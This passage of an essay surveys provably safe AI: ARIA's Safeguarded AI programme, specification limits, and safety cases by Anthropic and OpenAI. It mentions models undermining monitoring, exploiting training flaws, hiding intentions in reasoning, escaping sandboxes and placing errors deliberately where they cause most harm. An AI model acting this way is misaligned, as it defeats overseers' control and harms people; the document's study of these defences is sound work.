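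*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turns this idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification within the world model. If the specification limits risk, the claim to prove might be

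P(harm | action, M) ≤ ε,

where M is the world model and ε the accepted probability of harm.

Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a version that compares the action with doing nothing. Ammann directs the programme of that name at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One way to write her version is

P(harm | action, M) − P(harm | no action, M) ≤ ε.

The comparison matters whenever inaction is also dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 30 percent risk of dying without treatment and a 10 percent risk with the best treatment. With ε at 1 percent, the first formula forbids the treatment, while the second allows it because it lowers the risk.

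The proof can rest on a certificate. For the car, this could be the gap minus the braking distance, which the shield keeps above zero. Nobody can find such a quantity by hand for a power grid with a neural controller, but Ammann hopes that AI systems can find one and that a small trusted program can check it.

### A limit on a motor's torque

Suppose a network controls a motor in a robot arm, and the torque must never exceed 2 newton metres. The motor nominally produces 0.05 newton metres per ampere, so the program reduces every command above 40 amperes to 40. The proof that it does so takes a few lines and holds for all weights.

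However, the proof is about a number in the program, and the requirement is about a motor. If manufacturing differences allow up to 0.055 newton metres per ampere, 40 amperes can produce 2.2 newton metres. The current sensor may also read 2 percent too low, so that the true current is higher than the program's figure. To cover both errors, the limit has to fall to

0.98 · 2/0.055 ≈ 35.6 amperes.

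With an accurate sensor, a nominal motor then delivers at most 1.78 newton metres, so the guarantee leaves 11 percent of the permitted torque unused. Proof suits this case because engineers can measure both errors and decide whether the loss is acceptable.

Even a perfect torque limit is only a substitute for what people want, which is for the arm to injure nobody. A torque of 2 newton metres produces a force of 4 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm, about the weight of a 400-gram object. That force is harmless if the arm ends in a padded gripper, but it can injure someone if the gripper holds a scalpel.

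Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library, separates four levels in *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step from one to the next can go wrong. In the example, the property is that nobody gets hurt, and the specification is the torque limit. A proof connects the specification to the implementation, but the other two steps need measurements and judgement.

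### A request for help with a pathogen

Suppose the requirement is that a language model never helps anyone design a pathogen. One candidate specification is a list of dangerous genetic sequences that must not appear in any answer. A filter can enforce the list, and a proof that it does so would hold for all weights. But the model could still give the same help in words, or produce a harmful sequence that nobody had listed.

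Another candidate specification requires every answer to score below some threshold on a trained classifier. This is also formal, and the proof is trivial because the program withholds any answer that scores too high. Whether the specification rules out dangerous help then depends on whether the classifier recognises it, which is a question about another set of learned weights.

The comparison with doing nothing comes closest to what people mean. Suppose that one in a million people who ask a certain question about viruses intends harm, and that the answer raises such a person's chance of causing an outbreak from 0.05 to 0.1 percent. The answer then increases the probability of an outbreak by

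10⁻⁶ · 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

With ε set to 10⁻⁹, the model may answer. But if 100 in a million intend harm, the increase is 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the limit. The answer's wording is the same in both cases, and nobody knows which number is right. Choosing ε is no easier, because a limit of 10⁻⁹ per answer still permits an average of one extra outbreak per billion answers.

This requirement fits the middle position, since the equation is easy to write but no program can compute its terms. Other requirements, such as "never mislead anyone", may fit the pessimistic position. An authentic photograph can mislead readers if it appears beside a story about a different event, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether it is misleading. It is hard to see what specification they would all accept.

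### How much of the world a proof has to cover

Critics of provably safe AI object that proofs are about symbols and that no engineered system comes with a proof of what it will do in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. The guarantee covered the software, but the landing also depended on the parachute, the radar and the weather.

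Supporters reply that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. They add that engineers can design new machines with a proof in mind, so nobody has to verify every possible machine. The point about design is more convincing. Knowing the basic equations helps little when nobody can solve them for a whole motor, and engineers' models rest largely on measurement, as do the tolerances in the torque example. But a designer can choose a predictable motor, leave a margin and put a fence around the arm, which removes much of what would be hard to model.

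Design helps less when the thing the machine acts on is hard to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Simulation is far from supplying that knowledge. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one deliberately minimal cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

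Defenders of provable safety usually reply that proposals also include much narrower requirements, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This is a fair defence, and such a machine would be worth having, but its specification replaces "safe for humans" with a list of pathogens, so it has the same weakness as the list of forbidden sequences in the language model's filter.

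A similar difficulty arises even where everything is software. Proving that a program does what its owner wants requires a specification of that program, but proving that it will not damage any other computer on the internet would require a model of all those computers, including their undiscovered faults. A program that sends no messages would be provably harmless in this sense, but it would be of little use.

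### Verified code instead of the network

Tegmark proposes deploying code written by a network instead of the network itself, which avoids proofs about billions of weights. He argues that if a scientist invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, people would write the algorithm down and verify it rather than have the scientist fly the rocket. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be written as code grows with the network's intelligence. His team is trying the approach on the messaging app Signal.

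Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will keep deploying networks for those tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with the risks. The success rates Tegmark cites for AI-written proofs do not settle this, because they come from tasks that already had a formal specification, and recognising pedestrians has none. One could try to prove that a program extracted from a network gives the same answers as the network, but the program would then also make the network's mistakes.

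Hatfield-Dodds also considers tools without goals of their own an unstable stopping point. Once people have a tool that answers questions well, someone will turn it into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it for the best next action, passes the answer to a robot and repeats. Supporters can answer that verified hardware would block any command outside its specification. This works for the torque limit, but only on machines whose owners choose to install the check, and it doesn't protect people against harmful advice.

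### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

ARIA began a £59 million programme in 2024 to pursue much of this framework. It wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why he had stopped selecting applicants for the programme's machine-learning part. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already thought he would probably fund none of the applicants. Ammann writes that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof.

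When Dalrymple stepped back from leading the programme, ARIA announced a shift towards applications. In her plan of May 2026, Ammann treats timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

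ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme invites funding applications for security software ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Applicants must state their threat model, meaning what they assume an attacker can do. A separate team will then attack each verified system. The first round closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due a month later.

Software that has been proved correct can still be worth attacking, because the threat model may be wrong. For example, suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It accepts the correct password and no other, so it meets the obvious specification. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct. An attacker who can measure this delay can find the letters one by one in at most 8 · 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, about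 209 billion. Adding the running time to the specification would rule out this attack, but the attacker may then measure the machine's power consumption. The proof still narrows the attacker's search, because it rules out any ordinary bug that the specification excludes.

The programme has moved to cybersecurity, where people can write many of the specifications they need. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proving, and the programme is funding ways for people to audit both. It also includes research on how the people affected could decide which risks are acceptable. In the pathogen example, they would choose ε.

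### Safety cases for training

AI companies have turned to a looser form of argument, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and traces it to older safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine tests, expert judgement and proofs, so it can deal with requirements that people can state only informally.

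In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and undermine its own monitoring. Anthropic considered a bound on the probability of catastrophe ideal, but thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably out of reach. It later wrote a safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. The safety case examined nine representative ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. An argument of this kind can miss other ways, whereas a proof would cover every behaviour in the world model it uses.

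On 29 September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. To keep training from rewarding bad behaviour, OpenAI recommends reviewing the training tasks and penalising models that exploit flaws in them. For containment, it recommends attacking its own sandboxes with models from current training runs. Monitoring should include records that nobody can alter and a system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

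In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the guidelines' main headings, which also include written dissents, approval by senior leaders and investigations after incidents. Formal proof does not appear in the headings or in the Indian Express's account, though the guidelines themselves go into more detail. Mowshowitz considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

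Some of the recommendations would suit a proof even so. OpenAI wants automated graders, the programs that assign rewards, not to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions there. If g is the grader's score, c the reasoning and a the model's actions, the specification is

g(c, a) = g(c′, a)

for all actions a and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′. A proof could establish this for all weights by showing that no part of c reaches the grader. It would not establish that the reasoning stays honest, because rewards for the actions also change the weights that produce the reasoning. Network isolation is another candidate, as long as the specification covers every channel out of the sandbox.

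OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. A verified component could strengthen one of those layers without anyone having to define harm.

Theorems about training would have a larger role in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers, and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. The developer has to defend four claims:

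1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment does not push the error rate above a limit ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem could support the second claim if the judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. The first is harder to prove, since the general convergence theorems for deep networks guarantee only convergence to a stationary point. The fourth brings back the problem of specification. With an ε of 0.001, a system that gives 100,000 answers may be wrong 100 times. Most of these errors may do little damage if they fall at random, but a system that can choose where to make them could place all 100 where they do the most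 harm. The developer therefore still has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable and show that no choice of 100 errors leads to one.
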